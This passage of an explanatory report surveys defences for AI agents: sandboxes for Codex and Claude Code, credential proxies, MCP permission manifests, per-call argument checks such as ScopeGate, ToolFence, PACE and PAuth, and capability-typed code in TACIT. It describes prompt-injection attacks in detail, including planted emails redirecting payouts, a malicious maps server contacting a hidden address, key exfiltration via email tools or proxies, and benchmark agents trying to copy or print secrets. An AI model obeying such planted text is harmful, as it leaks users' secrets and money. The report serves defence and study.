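On macOS, Codex runs each command through Apple's "sandbox-exec" program, which applies a system called Seatbelt. Codex passes it a profile that lists the permitted operations, and Seatbelt refuses the rest. According to Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026), Codex blocks network access by leaving it out of the profile. If the user wants to allow certain sites, the profile permits connections only to a proxy on the same machine, which relays traffic and can check its destination. Apple gives developers little guidance on sandbox-exec, which Willison (2025) calls "grossly under-documented".

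Windows had no sandbox that suited Codex, so OpenAI's engineers built one from several Windows features. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that didn't need administrator rights. It limited writes properly by requiring both the user's permission and a second permission that the engineers created for the sandbox. To restrict network access, it changed settings to direct traffic to an address where nothing was listening, but any program could ignore those settings and connect directly. The engineers replaced this method with a separate Windows account for running Codex's commands. The Windows firewall blocks that account from the network, and a command can't avoid the block by ignoring settings. Installing this version requires administrator rights.

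### Containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly

Landlock and Seatbelt restrict the permissions of a command that runs directly on the user's system. Other methods run the command in a separate environment, and they differ mainly in how much of the host computer that environment shares.

| Method | What the command gets of its own | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock or Seatbelt | Nothing | Kernel, files and installed tools |
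| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | Kernel |
| Virtual machine | A kernel and simulated hardware | The physical machine and the software that divides it up |
| WebAssembly runtime | A block of memory | The runtime, and any functions it offers |

A container usually has its own files and tools, but its programs make system calls to the host's kernel, and a bug in that kernel can let them escape the container. A virtual machine runs a second kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must still break through the layer that simulates the hardware. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for this reason.

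WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that was first used in browsers. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls. It can only call functions that its runtime provides, so it can't access the network unless the runtime provides a function for that. The drawback is that developers have to compile their tools for WebAssembly or run them in an emulator.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototype sandboxes, one using WebAssembly, one using Apple's containers and one using the QEMU virtual machine. All three follow the same protocols, and Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code can run its commands in any of them, with access only to the folders and hosts the user allows. Stronger isolation protects the rest of the computer, but the agent can still damage any folder that the user shares with write access.

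OpenAI chose to keep commands on the user's system. Its *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026) points out that many developers customize their laptops as they work. Recreating that setup in a container takes effort, and some tools only run on the host. Wiesen gives similar reasons for rejecting Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, which is also missing from the Home edition of Windows.

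### The defaults of the Codex sandbox

OpenAI aims for conservative defaults that still let the agent do useful work. Four of these defaults apply when a user starts Codex in a project folder, called the workspace.

Codex can write anywhere in the workspace, with the exceptions below, so it can edit source code without asking about each change. OpenAI admits that the agent could use this access to plant malicious code that the user's other software later runs outside the sandbox.

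Some folders in the workspace are read-only, including ".git" and ".codex". The ".git" folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git, the version control program, runs automatically. The ".codex" folder contains Codex's own settings. If a command could write to these folders, it could leave behind a script that runs with the user's full access or loosen the sandbox for the next session. OpenAI doesn't mention a drawback, but saving a commit in Git also writes to ".git", so the sandbox blocks this routine step of programming.

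Codex can read almost any file that the user can read. Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from all over the computer, so limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. But this broad access means Codex may also be able to read files containing passwords or API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services.

Network access is off, so a command that has read a secret can't upload it, but it also can't download the packages a project depends on.

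These limits cover little beyond the commands that Codex runs. OpenAI lists MCP servers, app connectors and browser control among the features with separate controls. Claude Code has the same gap. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, its sandbox is off by default and covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file and web tools. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the built-in Read tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule prevents this. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

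### Reads outside the workspace

NVIDIA's red team divides its advice into controls that it considers mandatory and controls that it only recommends. Codex's defaults come close to the mandatory ones and depart from some of the others:

| Control | NVIDIA | Codex by default |
|---|---|---|
| Block the network, except known-good destinations | Mandatory | Blocks all of it |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Yes, except in temporary folders |
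| Block writes to agents' configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Only in certain folders |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | No |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | No |

NVIDIA is stricter than OpenAI about configuration files. Its list includes instruction files such as "CLAUDE.md" and ".cursorrules", which agents read at the start of a session and which are often in the open workspace. An attacker who gets a line into one of them can influence every later session. NVIDIA wants only the user to be able to change these files, by hand, with no option to approve an agent's proposed change. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* names three protected folders, ".git", ".codex" and ".agents", so an instruction file elsewhere in the workspace stays writable.

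NVIDIA and OpenAI disagree more sharply over reads. NVIDIA would deny reads outside the workspace by default and then allow what a task needs, such as a particular SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to another computer). OpenAI allows all reads by default and leaves users to exclude sensitive files. Codex can also enforce the stricter approach. OpenAI publishes a sample profile that blocks reads across the whole disk, then allows them in the workspace and for a minimal set of system files that common tools require. OpenAI's objection to making this the default is therefore about how many projects it would break, but it gives no figures.

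Broad read access does harm only if the data can get out. While the network is off, a command that reads an API key can't send it anywhere. But the command's output goes back to the model, and an agent that also has an email tool outside the sandbox can put the key in a message. Many users will also open the network, if only to install packages. OpenAI itself does so under an internal policy, described in *Running Codex safely*, that lets Codex reach expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. NVIDIA's advice therefore seems right for any agent that can send data out, while OpenAI's default is reasonable for one that can't.

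Restricting reads to the workspace also leaves the secrets inside it exposed. Many projects keep API keys in a file called ".env" next to the code. Codex users can add a rule that denies access to all these files, but a program that needs the keys to run will then fail.

### Credential proxies

An agent normally uses an API key to prove that it may use an online service. Developers often put the key in an environment variable, a setting that a program passes on to every program it starts. A sandbox doesn't hide the key there. Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands inherit Claude Code's environment variables by default, including any secrets in them.

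A credential proxy keeps real credentials out of the sandbox. Nono, an open-source program by the developer Luke Hinds and others, confines agents with Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. As Hinds explains in Help Net Security's *Nono*, each tool receives a "phantom" credential, a stand-in with no value of its own. When the tool contacts a service, Nono routes the request through a trusted proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy fetches the real credential from a store such as the operating system's keychain and adds it only to the request that goes to the approved service. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its credential gets only the stand-in.

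Keeping the key in a proxy is safer than putting it in an environment variable, where an attacker could steal it and use it from any computer until someone revokes it. But an attacker may not need the key. The proxy acts for the agent with access the agent lacks, so it can become a confused deputy.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a similar proxy, with a short code example that adds a secret to every request for "github.com". Suppose an agent behind such a proxy follows a planted instruction to copy a company's private code into a public repository on GitHub. Because the request goes to an approved site, the proxy attaches the secret and GitHub publishes the code. The attacker can then read the code, even though the agent never sees the secret.

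The proxy can restrict the agent more tightly if it checks more than each request's destination. Cloudflare's version runs the developer's own code on each request and can change or cancel the request, so a developer could limit the agent to reading from one repository. The developer could also give the proxy a credential that GitHub accepts only for that repository. Without such limits, the list of approved sites can allow more access than it appears to. GitLab also notes that an agent that takes over an approved service can use that service's own connections.

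### Tool servers and devices

MCP servers should run in their own sandbox, because many of them run on the user's computer with all the user's access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows a malicious server that supposedly looks up places on Google Maps. When the tool runs, it converts two lists of numbers in its code into the internet address 35.34.36.78 and contacts that address instead of Google. Nothing in the tool's description would alert the model or the user.

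AgentBound is modeled on Android's permission system, in which an app declares the permissions it needs. Each MCP server gets a manifest that lists the access it needs to files, system functions, the network, and peripherals, including the camera and the screen. A program called AgentBox runs the server and blocks any access the manifest doesn't list, without requiring changes to the server's code. A prompt injection can still cause the model to call the wrong tool, but it can't add anything to the manifest, so a maps server whose manifest lists only Google's address can't connect to an attacker's.

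An operating system can withhold devices much as it withholds files. On Linux, a camera appears as a special file such as "/dev/video0", and a program that can't open this file can't take a picture. Programs on many Linux desktops reach the screen through a socket, which a sandbox can also withhold. These controls are coarser than the "cam1" handle in the earlier example. Once a server can open the camera, the kernel doesn't count its images or distinguish stills from video, so a limit of five stills would need a separate program that operates the camera for the agent.

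Bühler and colleagues automatically generated manifests from the source code of the 296 most popular MCP servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. The developers who replied said that 80.9% were correct without changes and that AgentBound's list of permissions covered everything the servers needed.

That is accurate enough for a first draft, but roughly one manifest in five still needed correcting. Somebody notices when a manifest omits something, because the server breaks, but probably nobody notices when it allows too much, because everything works. A manifest generated from code also describes whatever the code does, which may include an attack if the server is malicious. The maps server hides its address from a casual reader, but a thorough generator could find it and list it as a requirement, so a person still has to check why a maps tool would need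 it.

Bühler and colleagues report that AgentBound blocked most of the threats in tests with several malicious servers and added 0.6 milliseconds on average. They exclude attacks that stay within what the manifest permits, and attacks that mislead the model without touching the system. For example, a server with legitimate access to a folder of contracts can still return a false summary of one.

### Opening things by name inside the sandbox

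Sandboxes have some features of a capability system. They list the permitted resources explicitly, and Landlock can narrow a process's list but never widen it. Landlock also uses something close to a capability when a process creates a file rule. The process opens the folder and passes the kernel the resulting file descriptor instead of the folder's name.

Otherwise, a sandbox differs from a capability system because programs inside it still have ambient authority, though over fewer resources. A command in the sandbox still opens files by name, and the kernel decides whether to allow this based on which process made the request. All programs in the sandbox share the same access, whichever part of the task they are doing.

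Landlock would not have prevented the accident at Tymshare, because the compiler needed to write in the directory that also held the billing records. Similarly, a Codex session that may write anywhere in the workspace can't reserve one file for one purpose. If planted text leads the agent to overwrite the wrong file in the project, the sandbox will allow it.

Linux can get closer to the real thing. Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before applying its ruleset, so a launcher could open two files, deny access to all others and then run the command, much like the capability version of "cat". WASI, a standard interface that gives WebAssembly programs access to files, works along these lines. The runtime opens chosen folders in advance, and the program can open files only by starting from one of them. (Linux also has a feature named "capabilities", but these are portions of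 the administrator's power and not references to resources.)

Coding agents rarely work this way because nobody knows in advance what they will need. Windows has a sandbox called AppContainer, which Wiesen describes as "capability-based" and designed for apps that know exactly what they need to access. OpenAI rejected it for Codex because the agent may run a shell, Git, Python, a package manager or any other program it chooses. This is a serious objection to handles for open-ended programming, but a much weaker one for an agent that only answers customers' emails, because a developer can list the few resources it uses.

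### When the sandbox cannot start

A sandbox depends on features that some computers lack. Linux containers, for example, often block the kernel functions that bubblewrap needs. Software must then either refuse to run or run without protection. OpenAI says Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the policy the user selected. Landlock's documentation recommends a "best-effort" approach for ordinary applications, in which a program applies whatever restrictions the kernel supports and runs without the rest. That makes sense for adding some protection to a trusted program, but it is risky when the sandbox is the main thing confining an agent.

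GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, lets agents carry out automated tasks called flows on its customers' build machines. *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how GitLab wraps each flow in Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, the same package that Claude Code uses. The sandbox blocks the flow from reading SSH keys and from contacting sites outside an approved list. If the package is missing, or the build machine doesn't allow it to create the sandbox, the flow runs anyway, with only a warning in the job's log. The agent can then contact any site that the build machine can reach.

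GitLab chose this so that flows would keep working. But the agent does its job just as well without the sandbox, so an administrator who has drawn up a list of approved sites may never learn that the list has no effect.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes a job fail rather than run without the sandbox. An administrator, or the owner of a top-level group of projects, has to turn it on, and individual projects can't turn it off. The setting only checks that the job has a command named "srt", the name of the sandbox program. A project that supplies its own system image or setup script decides which program has that name, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, it suggests restricting outbound traffic with a control outside the job, such as a firewall on the build machine.

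## Checking the arguments of every call

An operating system can't distinguish an agent paying the electricity bill from one paying a thief, because both payments are encrypted messages to the same bank. A sandbox that allows one therefore allows the other. Choosing the agent's tools carefully doesn't help either, since both payments use the same tool. Supporters of checks on each call conclude that software outside the model has to examine the arguments, such as the account and the amount, to decide whether to allow the payment.

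### What three agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop between model and tools. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether each one compares the concrete values in a proposed call with a policy before running it, and refuses the call if the values don't match the policy or the check itself breaks down. The paper gives the exact version of each, such as LlamaIndex 0.14.23, so that others can repeat the audit.

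By default, none of the three toolkits (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's) checked the argument values of every call. They all limited which tools the agent could use, which he calls "capability gating", though access to a tool falls well short of a capability in the sense used here. LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and relies on the limits of the API key, but within those restrictions it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplied. An attacker's account number has the same form as any other, so checking the form doesn't catch it.

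These are only defaults, and developers can add human approval or write their own checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that any of the frameworks has a vulnerability, and he couldn't inspect Stripe's remote server, which may check more. The finding is narrow but convincing, because anyone can read the same code. However, it describes the mid-2026 versions, and frameworks change quickly.

The gap matters if models propose unauthorized calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic counted all attempts, including any that would have been blocked. Cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

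### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a reference monitor between the model and its tools. The operator writes its policy, and nothing the model produces may influence that policy. Each proposed call goes through five stages:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: each restricted argument must have a value from its list of allowed values.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
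4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, trusted software must have attached a key that identifies this one operation, which helps to prevent a repeated request from paying twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every other stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

Suppose a shop's policy allows a payout tool to pay one account, "acct_MERCHANT_001", with a ceiling of $500. A line planted in a supplier's email leads the agent to propose a payout of $300 to "acct_ATTACKER_999". The call passes the scope stage because the policy lists the tool, but it fails authorization because the account isn't allowed, so the tool never runs. A payout of $5,000 to the shop's own account would pass authorization but fail the ceiling check. A payout of $300 to that account would go through, provided the software had attached a key.

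Even a comparison with a ceiling can go wrong. An early version of ScopeGate accepted "NaN", the value computers use for "not a number", as an amount, because a simple test for amounts above the ceiling doesn't catch it. Mellafe Zuvic found the error in testing, so ScopeGate now requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

To show that the gap is real, he tested a fixed call that changes a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal path made the change in a mocked payment system, but ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared unauthorized calls, which included disguised account names and malformed amounts. He then had another model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, telling the model why each call had failed. None of the model's 29 unauthorized attempts succeeded. ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

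This is reasonable evidence that the code follows its rules, but the samples are small, the payments were mocked, and one person wrote the audit, the monitor and the tests. Ten legitimate calls are too few to give a good estimate of how often ScopeGate would refuse legitimate calls. If it wrongly refused one in five, it would still have about a one-in-nine chance of allowing all ten.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) reports a far larger test of a similar check that his own company develops. He collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest that offered prize money for tricking a bank's payment agent, and replayed them on 14 models in a simulated bank. Where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. With the check in place, 25,370 payments still went through.

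But 140 in 76,842 is less than 0.2%, so the models seldom paid a forbidden recipient. They were much more willing to pay an approved one. When people tried to trick the models under a policy with a single approved recipient, the models requested a payment in 79% of runs. Uchibeke avoids calling these payments legitimate. The check had no basis for refusing them, because a list of approved accounts doesn't show whether the user wants to pay one of them today.

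### Where a value came from

A fixed list of accounts works for a shop with one payout account, but not for a personal assistant that has to pay a new plumber. One alternative is to check where the account number came from. Argument provenance requires trusted context to support any sensitive value, such as a recipient.

In AgentCap, the policy's author marks the recipient of a payment as a protected argument and sorts the agent's sources into trusted and untrusted. The user's task and selected fields that the application controls are trusted. Free text from documents and tool results is untrusted. AgentCap records which values each source made available, and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. If the user typed an account number that also appears in an email, the payment can go ahead.

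The rule has to apply to single arguments. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, since that is the task, but it shouldn't influence the recipient. A rule for the whole call either blocks a legitimate email or lets the page decide who receives it. Their monitor, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as "target" or "content", and each role a minimum level of trust. If the agent combines two values v₁ and v₂, the trust level τ of the result v is the lower of theirs:

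τ(v) = min(τ(v₁), τ(v₂))

An attacker therefore can't make a value trusted by having the agent mix it with something the user wrote.

PACT depends on correct labels, which are hard to produce automatically. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's software assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly. Fan and colleagues also tested PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while reading planted instructions. PACT stopped every attack on the three strongest models, but agents using those models completed only 38% to 46% of their tasks.

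Labels written by hand can also be wrong. Some attacks got past AgentCap because the policy had left an argument unprotected or a field unlabelled. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such policies, notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. A developer who labels everything from that tool as trusted also labels the attacker's text as trusted.

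A value can also come from a trustworthy source and still be wrong. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager. The agent instead picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check accepts the address because the directory is trusted. In 50 attacks of this kind, a provenance check alone stopped none.

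Accepting only values that appear word for word in the user's request blocked all 50 attacks, but also 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. In 13 of those tasks, the request used a familiar name for a database or web service instead of its address, and the other 3 did the same for a person. Ameur and colleagues' system, IntentFlow, first works out which values the request authorizes, using hand-made lists to translate such names into addresses. It blocked every attack and no legitimate task. However, the researchers supplied the correct reading of each request, so the test didn't measure how often a model would misread one. On a separate set of requests to database and web addresses, many of which IntentFlow couldn't resolve, it allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks.

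### ToolFence and PACE

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, settle where each value must come from before the agent reads anything untrusted. A language model that sees only the user's request and a vetted list of tools writes a set of capabilities for the task. Each capability specifies a tool, the kind of effect it may have and usually a number of calls. It also gives every argument one of three bindings:

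- Attested: the argument must equal an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record.
- Derived: the argument must appear in a particular field of what a particular tool returned during this session.
- Free: the agent may choose the value.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the account named in a bill. The amount is attested, and the account is derived from the bill. If a planted email leads the agent to propose a different account, ToolFence refuses the payment, even though the tool and the amount are correct. It also refuses if the agent tries to pay before opening the bill.

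An ordinary program then checks each call, with no language model involved. It allows a call c under a capability γ on this condition:

permit(c, γ) if and only if stage(γ) ∧ effect(c, γ) ∧ bindings(c, γ) ∧ uses(γ) > 0

A call is allowed only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the capability, every argument satisfies its binding, and the capability has a use left. The design models these conditions as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen only when the right tokens are in place. A tool result can supply the value for a derived binding, but it can never create a token that authorizes a call. If the agent needs a tool that nobody foresaw, a separate model reviews the proposal and may grant a new capability.

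On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero, while utility on tasks without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. With Llama 3.3, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system and 24.0% succeeded without the bindings. Utility under attack barely changed between the two. The higher attack success without bindings is direct evidence that checking arguments stops attacks that get past tool selection.

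ToolFence is much less effective against attacks that take many steps. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% still succeeded with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%. In another test, ToolFence wrongly admitted 5 of 285 unauthorized calls, all from one task in which the user's request said the attacker's account belonged to the user's "new landlord". Checking where the account came from can't catch this, because the user did supply it.

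*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines provenance with a check on what a call would do. The system keeps a graph of how data has moved during the task. Before each call, it looks for a path from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect and finds the smallest intervention that would cut the path, which is often to block the call. It also breaks the call down into effects, each with an operation and a target, and compares these with permissions drawn only from the user's request.

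The path check and the effect check can give different results. For example, an email that summarises a web page contains untrusted data, but it may be what the user requested. The tested version of PACE can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check finds it authorized. The designers' proof that PACE cuts every dangerous path in its graph applies to a stricter version without this exception, so it does not cover the version they tested.

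The tests covered eight benchmarks and three families of models. PACE had the lowest attack success, or tied for the lowest, in 76 of 79 comparisons, and utility on the full benchmarks fell by at most three percentage points. An automated attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it.

In a further experiment, the checks ran separately on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. The path check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, with utility at 64.6%. Knowing that untrusted text influenced a call therefore isn't enough to decide whether to refuse it, because untrusted text influences most of what a useful agent does. Comparing the call with the request was a much better basis for that decision. On a sample from AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks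 require agents to change plans and follow legitimate instructions from third parties, even the full system halved utility, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### Permission for an operation with its operands

Many online services already use OAuth to limit what outside software may do. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users decide whether an app may read their contacts. The user approves one or more scopes, and the app receives a token that covers them. An agent that uses a bank or mail service often holds such a token.

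Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that scopes are too broad for agents. A scope specifies an operator, such as "transfer", but not its operands, such as the amount and the recipient. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can only ask her whether the agent may make transfers. Once she agrees, the token also lets the agent send $5,000 to someone else.

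Finer scopes help only to a limited extent. A bank could offer "transfer up to $500", but it can't define a scope for every combination of amount and recipient. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request permission for specific values, such as "$100 to Bob". The application can't use it to request "a quarter of my Citi balance", because the amount is unknown until the agent looks up the balance. The user would then have to approve each step as its values became known, and people who get many such requests tend to turn on automatic approval.

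Sharma and colleagues propose making the task itself the permission, in a system called PAuth. Suppose the user writes that if her Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. PAuth works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into simple code. From this code, ordinary software works out which call the bank should expect. For Chase, the call is transfer(user, Citi, balance / 4), on condition that balance > 1,000.
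3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the value and how Citi obtained it.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and accepts the payment.

If a prompt injection changes the amount to $301 or replaces the recipient, the call no longer matches, and Chase asks the user to confirm that exact payment.

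The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. It stopped all 634 calls and would have prompted the user about each one. With the original wording, it authorized 71 of the 100 tasks without prompting the user. The other 29 left details unstated or in a file, and PAuth authorized them too once the researchers had written those details into the task.

The result is impressive, but it depends on conditions that the web doesn't yet meet. Every participating service has to run a language model and translate the task correctly, and it can also read the whole task. Sharma and colleagues expect translation errors to cause unnecessary questions far more often than wrong payments, since a faulty rule is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. That seems right for random errors, but it is less reassuring when the task is ambiguous, a problem they deliberately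 set aside.

### When a handle already names the account

A supporter of handles could reply that much of this checking makes up for badly designed tools. The recipient needs checking only because the tool accepts any account number the model writes. Suppose the user picks the electricity company from her saved payees, and the software gives the agent a handle, "pay1", that allows one payment of up to $120 to that company. The tool takes only a handle and an amount. Planted text can't change the recipient, and nobody has to trace where an account number came from. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes an experimental runtime that follows the same principle. The runtime itself determines which resource a grant covers, and a hint in the call can't override the result.

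For a task like this, the reply is right. The agent's handle determines whom it may pay, though a monitor must still compare the amount with the ceiling. ScopeGate gives equivalent protection if its list contains only one account. Both designs protect the user because somebody fixed the account before the agent read anything hostile.

A payment capability restricts the amount less tightly than the payee. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. With "pay1", a forged reminder could lead the agent to pay $119 for an $80 bill, although the money would still go to the electricity company.

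An attacker may also loosen the bounds before anyone issues the handle. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examines the Agent Payments Protocol, in which users sign mandates that limit what an agent may buy. In one attack it describes, a merchant targets a user who wants a $50 camera. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need a limit of $80 and that the payee will become known at checkout. The user believes this and signs a mandate with an $80 limit and no named payee. The merchant then charges $80, which the mandate allows. The paper proposes that the signing software show the exact maximum and whether the payee is missing, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit.

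Handles are harder to use when the right value becomes known only during the task. In one PAuth task, the agent must refund $10 that a friend has just sent. Nobody can issue a handle to the friend's account in advance, because the agent first has to look up who sent the money. A bank could solve this by returning each transaction with a handle that permits a refund to the sender, up to the amount received. The agent would then choose a transaction without writing an account number. PAuth gets a similar result by using an envelope to check that the recipient is the sender of a $10 payment that the bank itself reported. Both methods work because a trusted service, in this case the bank, has a record of who sent the money.

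Sometimes an agent obtains a new resource whose powers nobody knows in advance. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, consider an agent with $20 to rent one computer for read-only work. Even if the price, order and delivery are all correct, the provider may return a login with an administrator's powers. In their design, trusted software quarantines the new login, uses the provider's records to find out what it allows, and compares that with the limits of the task. The software gives the agent a handle only after this check, and the agent never sees the login itself. In tests on prepared cases, the rules accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Software can therefore issue handles partway through a task, but it must first perform a check much like the ones that handles were supposed to make unnecessary.

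The hardest values to check appear only in text that someone else wrote, such as the account number on a new plumber's invoice. No bank, directory or other trusted service can verify the number and turn it into a handle. AgentCap would refuse the payment unless the user had also typed the number or the policy treated invoices as trusted. ToolFence would accept the number on the invoice, even if a thief had changed it, because the user told the agent to pay that invoice. PAuth would prompt the user, which is probably best for a payment, though she may not know whether the number is correct either.

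Provenance checks also have to recognise a value when it reappears. PACE scans for protected data in a set of common encodings, but it can miss data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split. Values are easier to track if the agent writes its plan as a program, because they then pass from one named variable to another.

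## Checking an agent's code before it runs

Some leaks result from two operations that are each legitimate. Suppose an agent reads a confidential contract because its task requires it, then sends its next request to the company that hosts its language model, as it does at every step. If the request contains the contract's text, the company now has the contract. A sandbox that permits both operations can't prevent this leak, because the harm comes from data passing from one to the other.

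In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues at EPFL propose that the agent write its actions as a program, in a language whose types record every capability the program can use. A compiler checks the program before it runs and rejects it if it could leak a secret or exceed its access. The researchers would rather make the language safe than rely on the model to behave well.

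Many agents already write short programs that combine several tool calls. Checking the whole program before it runs also prevents half-finished actions. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives the example of a snippet that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the surrounding program needs a number. The compiler rejects the snippet before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. A system that caught the error only while running the snippet would already have changed the balance.

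### What capture checking records

Programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers, text and dates. In many languages the compiler checks the types before the program runs, so that a function that takes a number never receives a date. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds a list of capabilities to a value's type. In Scala, a capability is an ordinary value, such as an open file or a network connection.

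A function that receives text and returns a whole number has the type "String -> Int" if it holds no capabilities, and "String ->{log} Int" if it also writes to a file called "log". Programmers rarely have to write the capabilities in braces, because the compiler works most of them out from the code.

The compiler also tracks capabilities that are wrapped in other objects. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* gives the example of a logger, an object that writes messages to a file. The type of a function that uses the logger lists the logger, and the logger's type lists the file.

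If a function holds the set of capabilities C, and the program calls for a function that may hold at most the set D, the compiler accepts it when:

C ⊆ D

When D is empty, only a function that holds no capabilities qualifies. Programmers call such a function pure. It can compute and return a result from its input, but it can't write a file, contact a server or print a message, because each of those actions requires a capability.

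The list includes everything a function might use, even if a particular run doesn't use it, so the compiler sometimes rejects harmless code. The theory comes from *Capturing Types*, a 2023 paper by Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and three colleagues. The core of the type system has machine-checked proofs.

### Three snippets

An agent that needs to read a lease could write this:

```
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
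  access("lease.txt").read()
}
```

The code between the braces, called a block, receives a capability for the folder "/contracts" and returns the text of the lease. Text holds no capabilities, so the compiler accepts the snippet. A small change makes it unsafe:

```
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  () => access("lease.txt").read()
}
```

The symbols "() =>" turn the second line into a function that reads the file whenever someone calls it, perhaps much later. The function's type lists the folder's capability. That capability exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result can't include it, and the compiler rejects the snippet. In one benchmark run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from a similar block, and the compiler rejected the code for the same reason.

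A library, rather than the compiler, checks that "lease.txt" is inside "/contracts". It does this while the snippet runs and refuses any path outside the folder. The types control which capabilities the code can use and for how long, but each request still needs an ordinary check that it stays within bounds.

The other two examples concern a secret:

```
val secret = readClassified("secrets/api-key.txt")
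secret.map(text => text.length)
```

The first line reads an API key and calls the result "secret". The key arrives in a wrapper called "Classified", which the agent's code can't open. The "map" operation applies a function to the hidden text and wraps the result, but it accepts only pure functions. Counting characters is pure, so the compiler allows it, and the agent gets a wrapped number that it can't read.

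Now suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to copy the key into another file:

```
secret.map(text => outFile.write(text))
```

This function's type lists the capability "outFile", but "map" accepts only functions that list no capabilities, so the compiler rejects the snippet and the key stays where it was. Odersky and colleagues found attempts of this kind in their benchmark runs, including one to print a key, which would have put it in the output that the hosted model reads. A pure function also can't open a file itself, because "requestFileSystem" requires a capability that the function doesn't have.

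### How TACIT runs a snippet

The group built these ideas into TACIT, short for Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without being rewritten in Scala. It handles each snippet as follows:

1. The agent sends the snippet as the argument of a tool call.
2. The compiler checks it. If it fails, the error message goes back to the model, which can correct the code and try again.
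3. An accepted snippet runs in a Scala session, which can keep its variables from one turn to the next.
4. The snippet reaches files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library.
5. The output goes back to the agent.

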